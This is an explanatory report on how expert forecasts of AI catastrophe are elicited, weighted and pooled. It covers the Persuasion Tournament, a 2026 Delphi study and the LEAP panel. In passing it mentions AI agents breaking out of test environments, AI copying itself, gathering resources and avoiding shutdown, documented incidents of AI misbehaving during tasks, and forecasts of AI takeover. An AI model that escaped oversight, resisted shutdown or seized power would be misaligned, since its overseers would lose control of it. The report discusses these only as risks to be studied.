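Cooke and Louis Goossens compared the two approaches in 45 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives two reasons to be cautious about this result. Cooke and Goossens scored the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, and the score was the product of calibration and information, which the method is designed to maximise.

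The real test of performance weights is how well they work on questions other than the seed questions used to set them. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how the model performed on such questions and whether it encouraged experts to report their beliefs honestly. According to Cooke's (2008) reply, Clemen thought that performance weights had no significant advantage outside the seed questions. Cooke called this the most important issue Clemen had raised.

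In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) compared performance weights with equal weights in 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the performance weights using 80% of the seed questions in each study, scored the results on the rest, and repeated this for the different ways of dividing the questions. Performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies, and their combined score was typically 1.6 times as high. This advantage came entirely from narrower ranges, since equal weights were slightly better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Someone planning for catastrophes might reasonably prefer the wider ranges. The advantage of performance weights was much smaller in panels where even the best expert had a calibration score below 0.5.

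Holding questions back also makes the test noisy. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one division of the questions, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on the division. Cooke and colleagues therefore added a test that used all the questions. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. If experts' performance differed only by luck, their average calibration score would be above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was above it in 20. This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least on the kinds of question in the test.

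It is less clear whether a dozen or so questions can identify those experts. In a paper cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Calleo adds that seed questions often share a cause. If terrorism rises everywhere in one year, an expert who failed to foresee it will be wrong about eight regions, and the score will count this as eight mistakes. In one study of political violence, 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. All 15 experts who answered every question had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the method gave 98% of the weight to one of them. Correcting for the shared causes reduced that to 85%, and the panel as a whole still looked badly calibrated. Shared causes also weaken tests that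 hold some questions back, because the same surprise affects both the held-back questions and the rest. Calleo regards the dispute over performance weights as still open.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Performance weights would be attractive for AI threats if someone could test the experts on suitable questions. The closest attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in AI and other global risks, and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The tournament's original report counts 80 experts, 32 of them on AI, which leaves 89 superforecasters. The institute's web page *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* instead gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Participants made forecasts alone,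 then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for the other extinction risks. The gap was widest for AI, and months of argument did little to close it.

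Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* evaluates forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, while experts had given 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and their accuracy over all the questions was nearly the same. Both were far more accurate than members of the public, but the typical individual was no more accurate than a rule that assumed no change. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than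 the typical individual.

The correlations between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their concern about long-run risks were all close to zero. Trusting the better forecasters would therefore not settle the dispute about extinction, because they were on both sides of it.

### Weighting experts without good test questions

A supporter of performance weights could reply that only the AI questions are relevant, and that the experts did better on those. As a rough illustration, if the two groups are weighted in proportion to the probabilities they gave to the four AI results, the experts get 72% of the weight. The weighted average of the extinction estimates is then 2.3%, compared with 1.7% under equal weights. This change is small next to the eightfold gap between the groups, and the four questions probably provide less evidence than four independent ones would, because the same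 unexpectedly fast progress decided them all. Calleo's objection applies fully here.

Predicting a benchmark score also tests whether someone understands how fast AI is improving, but not their views on whether a very capable system would try to harm people or whether people could stop it. Two people might agree completely about capabilities in 2030 and still give probabilities of extinction that differ a hundredfold.

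Testing experts directly on rare events would take too long. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% probability and another gives each 0.1%. The first forecaster's estimates imply a 37% chance that none of the disasters occurs, and the second's imply a 90% chance. If none occurs, the result favours the second forecaster by a factor of only about 2.5, and there are not 100 comparable AI disasters to ask about.

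Seed questions could still help with quantities closer to the evidence, such as how often AI agents will break out of test environments next year or how quickly companies will fix a class of software flaw. An analyst could weight experts by their answers to seed questions when combining estimates of those quantities, and weight them equally for the later steps towards catastrophe. Equal weights are easier to defend for the probability of catastrophe itself, mainly because the available tests cannot justify any others.

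### Two camps and their average

Even with equal weights, the analyst still needs a pooling rule, the formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. The choice of rule mattered in a follow-up that the institute ran in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. By the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

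The arithmetic mean of these two figures is about 10%. The other common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The concerned group's odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and the sceptics' are 0.0012 ÷ 0.9988, or about 0.0012. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, about 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

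The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks one camp has the correct probability but has no idea which, because it gives 20% and 0.12% a half chance each. The geometric mean of odds makes sense if everyone is estimating the same figure and their errors multiply the odds, so that one person's tenfold overestimate cancels another's tenfold underestimate. If a discovery makes everyone multiply their odds by four, the geometric mean also rises fourfold, whether the update comes before or after the analyst combines the answers. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 25% but combining first gives 31%.

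The rules also respond differently to tiny probabilities. The lowest final answer from any sceptic was 0.0001%. The table compares the results if the sceptics' median had been that low.

| Pooling rule | Camps at 20% and 0.12% | Camps at 20% and 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 0.05% |

The geometric mean of odds changes greatly depending on whether sceptical experts answer one in a thousand or one in a million, while the arithmetic mean barely changes. A single answer of zero also makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts answered. This sensitivity is a serious weakness because people are bad at telling such small probabilities apart.

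Taking the median doesn't avoid the problem. Every sceptic finished at 2% or below and every concerned participant at 2.4% or above, so the median of all 22 people is 2.2%, the midpoint between the most worried sceptic and the least worried concerned participant. The other 20 people could change their answers a good deal without affecting it.

A single number cannot show that experts are divided into two camps. Cooke and colleagues give an example in which one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts think is very unlikely. Averaging the two distributions preserves both possibilities. Similarly, a funder who hears "10%" may plan for a moderate risk that neither camp expects.

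In the invented example, estimates for misalignment ranged from 0.01% to 10%. The arithmetic mean of those two is 5%, giving an expected loss of 40 million deaths. The geometric mean of their odds gives 0.33% and 2.7 million deaths. Misalignment ranks above misuse either way. But with 8 million deaths instead of 800 million, the break-even probability was 1.5%, so the pooling rule would decide which threat ranks first. With either death toll, misuse ranks first on the sceptic's own estimates, which can't be seen from the pooled figure.

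Estimates of the size of a harm need even more care because, unlike probabilities, they aren't capped at 100%. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' single-number estimates often include errors so extreme that averaging more of them makes the result worse. Combining full distributions works better. In one American study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct answer was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the medians of their combined distributions were close to 200. Experts on AI threats should likewise give a range for the death toll, so that one guess in the billions doesn't determine the average.

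### How far the two groups moved

The participants in the 2023 project had eight weeks to change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and had regular one-to-one video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

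Little of even this small change came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said the reason was how governments and the public had responded to AI since the recent release of GPT-4. One cited what happened to other species after humans appeared, one had come to think AI takeover more likely and outright catastrophe less likely, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

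Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they differed about what would follow. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each side could state the other's best arguments well. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

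The choice of pooling rule depends on why the experts disagree. The geometric mean of odds suits answers that differ because of random error around a shared estimate. When experts hold rival views of how the world works, the arithmetic mean of probabilities fits better. The weight it gives each view is still arbitrary, though, because it depends only on how many people with that view the organisers invited.

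### Who answers, and what they are asked

Rosenberg and colleagues chose equal numbers of sceptics and concerned participants to study their disagreement, so the panel's average does not represent expert opinion. If they had invited three sceptics for every concerned participant, and each group's typical answer had stayed the same, the arithmetic mean would have been 5% and the geometric mean of odds 0.45%. Every panel has this problem to some degree. In the Persuasion Tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI one of the greatest dangers.

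Credentials alone are not a reliable way to choose experts. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, cite research in which years of experience and publication records were poor predictors of accuracy. They also warn that people who are eager to take part may hold stronger opinions than those who decline. If there are enough qualified people, the organiser can select from them at random, and in any case should record why others refused. For AI threats, it would also make sense to include people who know about the later steps of a pathway, such as epidemiologists, emergency planners and experts on power grids, because AI researchers have no special knowledge of questions such as how many people would survive a collapse.

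Wording can matter as much as the choice of experts. The 2023 project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that would last at least a million years. It also asked about other outcomes, and the gap between the groups changed greatly:

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
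| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing and about whether anyone would survive. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Asking only about extinction by 2100 would exaggerate how far apart the groups are, while asking only about the next thousand years would hide a disagreement that matters for what to do now.

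Estimates of tiny probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The odds version also listed some very unlikely events for comparison, which may explain part of the difference. Forecasters who are used to probabilities may be less susceptible, but the survey did not cover them. Since a hundredfold error near zero can largely determine the geometric mean of odds, an organiser should ask for small probabilities as both odds and percentages and return any contradictory answers to the expert.

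Other precautions take little effort. Jiang and colleagues recommend including a practice question and having two independent specialists check the wording. Hemming and colleagues gave background data only where people needed it to understand a question, because people tend to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Opening a question about AI takeover with a famous researcher's estimate would tend to bias answers in the same way.

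### Reporting the spread and studying the disagreement

An elicitation is most useful to a funder when it reports the average along with the pooling rule, the range of answers, any split into camps and each camp's reasons. The reasons show what kind of work might help. In the 2023 project, the groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A funder who doubts that society will respond well has a reason to pay for regulation and emergency planning, and one who expects dangerous goals to be common has a reason to pay for research on how training produces them.

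Research can also target the questions that divide the camps. The participants and organisers of the 2023 project came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 might change people's minds. They collected quick forecasts on 33 of them and detailed ones on four, and rated them partly by value of information, meaning how much learning the answer was expected to change a person's belief. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics more, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. The 44 incidents METR had documented by 2026 are relevant evidence, but misbehaving during a task is easier than surviving independently.

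Even that question would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is partly because a person's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so a sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher. The two groups' best cruxes were also mostly different. The concerned group would learn the most from progress in alignment research, while the sceptics would learn more from the development of lethal technologies and from demonstrations of AI seeking power. Testing only one of these would leave the views of half the panel roughly unchanged.

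The camps may also disagree less about what to do than about the probabilities. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity. An elicitation should therefore ask experts both how likely they think the harm is and which measures they would support. Where both camps favour the same work, a funder can fund it before they agree on the probability.

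## What have expert panels said about AI threats, and why do their rankings differ?

Two large panels estimated the dangers of AI between September 2025 and June 2026, using very different definitions of catastrophe. The first panel, which counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing one by 2030. In the second, which required the death of a tenth of humanity, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even if AI progressed rapidly. Anyone comparing panels has to check for such differences in the questions before concluding that the experts disagree.

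### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, using the 24 categories of the AI Risk Repository. Each expert had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose workings are hard to explain. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

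For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Putting 20 points on the top level meant a 20% chance of catastrophe. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no further safeguards against AI risks, and under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts. Saeri and colleagues numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and ranked the risks by their mean severity. These five came first under business as usual:

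| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

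"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or malfunction. This category overlaps with the one for weapons and cyberattacks. "Competitive dynamics" is a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems. "False information" covers falsehoods that AI spreads without anyone intending it.

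The order of these five carries almost no information. The first and fifth differ by 0.05, and a panel could change a mean by that much by moving five of its hundred points up one level. The catastrophe probabilities are further apart, but their intervals overlap. A rough calculation that assumes the groups of raters contain different people suggests that both dangerous capabilities and the category of weapons and cyberattacks rank above false information, while the other differences are too small to trust. The intervals show only how much the averages might change with another sample of similar experts, so an error shared by the whole field would not widen them.

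Misalignment missed the top five. The experts gave it a 9% chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations, 8 points lower than under business as usual, so the business-as-usual figure was about 17%. That is level with competitive dynamics and higher than false information. A risk can have a higher chance of catastrophe and still rank lower, because mean severity also depends on the other four levels. Take two invented risks:

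| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 2% | 15% | 35% | 35% | 13% | 3.42 |
| Risk B | 3% | 20% | 35% | 25% | 17% | 3.33 |

Risk A ranks higher, but financial losses on the study's scale rise roughly a hundredfold with each level. If all harm rose that way, risk B's expected loss would be 29% larger than risk A's.

In their comments on misalignment, the experts disagreed widely. One expected that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which would let a misaligned system mount sustained attacks on infrastructure. Another doubted that AI tools could form their own goals yet. A third expected many small failures by narrow systems instead of one large failure. Saeri and colleagues found that disagreement about severity was greatest over the probability of the catastrophic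 level, and they list misalignment among the risks where the lack of past cases increased this disagreement.

### A single level for $100 billion and for extinction

The catastrophic level covers everything from 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses to human extinction, so it has the same range compression problem as the risk matrix. It also includes less tangible harms, such as a global collapse of democracy. Equating the two thresholds values one death at $100,000, whereas the thresholds in California's law on frontier AI imply $20 million. At the law's ratio, a loss of $100 billion would match 5,000 deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalents may be wrong, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might rank with 100 million deaths.

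The financial threshold makes the top level much easier to reach, especially if losses can build up over five years. One expert doubted that pragmatic mitigations could keep losses from discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, so biased hiring and lending software could reach the same level as a pandemic that killed a million people. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than that each year. The change left a loss of $50 billion without a level.

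The scale also ignores benefits. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panellist who called the question "severely flawed" for this reason. If generative AI put 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 out of work for a year, the loss would count as substantial harm, even if everyone else gained.

Applying the scale to the invented example shows what it does to a ranking. Misuse and misalignment are both catastrophic if they happen, and the structural threat, judged equivalent to 50,000 deaths, is severe. If each threat does negligible harm when it does not happen, the results are:

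| Threat | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss (deaths or equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1.90 | 0% | 15,000 |
| Misuse | 1.24 | 6% | 120,000 |
| Misalignment | 1.16 | 4% | 32 million |

Each measure ranks a different threat first. The real panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities could correspond to very different expected losses, depending on whether the experts were mostly thinking of expensive cyberattacks or the end of civilisation.

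### Severity and concern

The experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, this time from all 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality were each chosen by 21.6%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5%, so even the most common choice was picked only about twice as often as chance would predict.

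Competitive dynamics and false information are in the top five for severity but not for concern. Overreliance on AI rose the most, from 20th by severity to eighth by concern. The rankings may differ partly because experts were judging risks outside their own field, where vivid examples carry more weight. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the experts cared about things the severity scale left out, and some of the experts' written reasons support this. One expert deliberately passed over risks that others would probably fix soon, and chose overreliance because it would grow unnoticed and be hard to reverse. Another chose the loss of human agency partly because they expected people to neglect it.

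These experts judged where attention was most needed rather than how much harm to expect. A funder might find their answers more useful than the severity ratings. But other experts chose the risks they thought largest, and the percentages combine both kinds of answer.

### Why the effect of mitigations is not tractability

Every risk became less severe in the experts' eyes under pragmatic mitigations, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The chance of catastrophe fell as follows for misalignment and four of the leading risks:

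| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

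Saeri and colleagues warn in the paper against reading the falls as a measure of tractability and sending money where they are largest. A large fall could mean that a risk is easier to reduce, that work on it is already under way, or only that the estimate started high and had further to fall, and the study's design cannot separate these explanations. The study also did not ask experts which measures would work or what they would cost. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the web page that presents the study, nevertheless encourages the tractability reading by introducing the experts' comments on the remaining risks as views on "tractability".

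Proportional falls partly allow for the different starting points. By this measure, competitive dynamics falls the most of the five risks and power centralisation the least, although both are structural, and misalignment is in the middle. But the experts may have imagined quite different mitigations, because Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid steering them. One expert who commented on misalignment attributed much of the reduction to slower AI progress and to governments forcing AI companies to improve security. An expert who pictured only better testing would have been rating a cheaper and weaker programme.

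### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to answer regular surveys, or waves, about AI. The panel began with more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the early forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Much of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if the experts agreed.

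The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

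The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute asked for one forecast in case AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and another in case it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
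|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed so many people. A similar dispute about society's response divided the two camps in the 2023 project.

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, which is the death toll from misalignment in the invented example. But the forecasts do not give a probability for misalignment alone, because they cover every way AI could cause such a catastrophe, including misuse and war.

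The question most relevant to structural threats was about democracy. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of eight large democracies, including the United States, India and Germany, would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, experts expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same.

### A dispute about wording

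Forecasts that depend on slow or rapid progress are most useful when readers know how likely each is. LEAP had asked about this in an earlier wave, and its report first put the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030 at 23%. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the institute had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events.

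The two questions have different answers. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it wrongly if it does not. The share they should predict is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The 23% in the report was an average of such predicted shares, and readers can't infer from it what the experts believed about AI. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, which was three and a half pages long, so some of the answers may have been ordinary probabilities instead of predicted shares.

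The institute corrected the report but defended the design. It argued that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but forecasts can still be scored against a count of the panel's votes. It also argued that the error affected one of 18 questions and none of the main findings. Both points are fair, but the question was the closest thing in the report to an overall forecast of AI progress. As titotal proposes, the institute could also have asked for the plain probability and scored only the prediction about the panel.

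The ninth wave's forecasts of catastrophe avoid this problem because experts gave probabilities of deaths in a stated scenario. To get an overall probability, however, a reader needs a separate estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

### Comparing the two panels

The table sets the main results side by side. The Delphi figures are averages across experts, and the LEAP figures are medians.

| Panel | Who answered | What counts | By | Condition | Result |
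|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, dangerous capabilities | 120 experts on that risk | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion or equivalent | 2030 | Business as usual | 21.5% |
| Delphi, dangerous capabilities | Same | Same | 2030 | Pragmatic mitigations | 12% |
| Delphi, misalignment | 125 experts on that risk | Same | 2030 | Business as usual | About 17% |
| Delphi, misalignment | Same | Same | 2030 | Pragmatic mitigations | 9% |
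| LEAP, any AI cause | Experts from several fields | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2050 | None | 62% |
| LEAP, any AI cause | Superforecasters | Same | 2050 | None | 70% |
| LEAP, any AI cause | Experts from several fields | Over 10% of humanity | 2030 | Slow or rapid progress | 0.08% or 1% |
| LEAP, any AI cause | Experts from several fields | Same | 2050 | Slow or rapid progress | 1% or 5% |

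Most of the gap between 21.5% and 1% comes from the difference in thresholds. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count in the Delphi study but would not meet a threshold of killing a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues make the same point about the earlier forecasting tournaments, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% with a threshold of 800 million deaths.

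How the experts' estimates are combined also matters, because a few very worried experts can raise an average far above the median. The Delphi experts disagreed most about the catastrophic level, so their medians may well have been lower than the published averages.

For the smaller LEAP event, multiplying the median expert's 62% by the one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031 gives about 15%. This event requires only 50 deaths, compared with a million in the Delphi study, and it has the same financial threshold and can have any AI cause. Its probability should therefore be well above the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone, but it is lower. This means the different death thresholds cannot explain the whole gap between the two studies' estimates.

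Some of the remaining difference comes from the questions. LEAP's forecasters had to imagine a single event, whereas the Delphi experts could add up losses over five years or count the decay of democratic institutions. Some probably comes from real differences between the people surveyed. The Delphi experts rated the risks they specialise in, and many volunteered or were recommended by colleagues. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried. The team chose specialists over forecasters with a record of accuracy because it thought generalists could not tell 24 technical risks apart.

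Experts and superforecasters also disagree differently on the two scales. In the Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities than AI experts for the worst outcomes. In LEAP, superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about an event with 50 deaths. So superforecasters accept that AI will do serious damage, but they are sceptical about the steps from a serious accident to mass death, where evidence is thinnest.

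Other expert bodies have avoided giving probabilities. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that a United Nations panel of 40 scientists concluded in July 2026 that nobody can currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Experts could agree with that statement whether they put the chance at 0.08% or 21.5%. The statement supports taking precautions but doesn't help anyone choose between threats.

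### How forecasts of AI progress have moved

Both surveys are already old for this field. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere with events up to October 2026. Todd, who is on the panel, was more optimistic than most members about FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In the early waves, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

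Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. People also took up AI faster than forecasters expected. Most forecasters predicted that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the true figure was 5.7%. By July 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed the superforecasters' prediction for the end of the year. But most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment so far. They may therefore not have underestimated harm in the same way, since AI's abilities and use can grow faster than expected without a large effect on the wider economy.

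The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, has revised its forecasts several times over the same period. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved the median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

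The large change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then. They now all think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

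These forecasts rely heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors. But several simpler extrapolations gave them dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes similar revisions by others, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

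LEAP's members expect artificial general intelligence much later. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports their median forecast that by 2050 more than half the panel would agree that it exists. The definition is demanding, since the system must be on sale, outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The forecast also depends on when the panel will agree, as in the question that titotal criticised. Even so, definitions alone can't explain a gap of more than twenty years.

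Using LEAP's conditional forecasts, someone who raised the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75%, and assumed slow progress otherwise, would double their probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, from 2% to 4%. An AI that can do all AI research would not be enough for the rapid scenario, which also requires great skill at physical tasks, so a smaller increase may be right.

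Faster AI progress has a stronger effect over short periods. Moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the experts' probability by about 12 for 2030 but by 5 for 2050 and 2100, because some of the danger arrives earlier. In a survey that looks five years ahead, like the Delphi study, faster progress would probably raise misalignment more than fraud or false information, which do not depend on AI becoming much more capable. If Saeri and colleagues repeated their study today, misalignment might enter the top five even if no expert had changed their mind about the danger of a very capable system.

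### Where the panels agree

The case for prioritising cyberattacks depends the least on any one study's design. In the Delphi study, the category of weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest mean severity, ranked first among the experts' concerns and still had a 12% chance of catastrophe after mitigations. LEAP's forecasters answered different questions but also named cyberattacks among the most likely causes of serious harm. The agreement doesn't extend to other weapons. LEAP's forecasters mentioned deliberate weaponisation less often, and the Delphi category doesn't show whether its raters had malware or pathogens in mind. An engineered pathogen would also matter more at a threshold of a million deaths than at a threshold of 50.

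The expert panels partly support concern about concentrated power. It ranked fourth by severity and second by concern in the Delphi study, and LEAP's experts thought rapid AI progress would make large democracies more likely to become authoritarian. But companies could also gain a great deal of power within a country that remains democratic, which LEAP's question would not measure.

Several other priorities depend on a single design:

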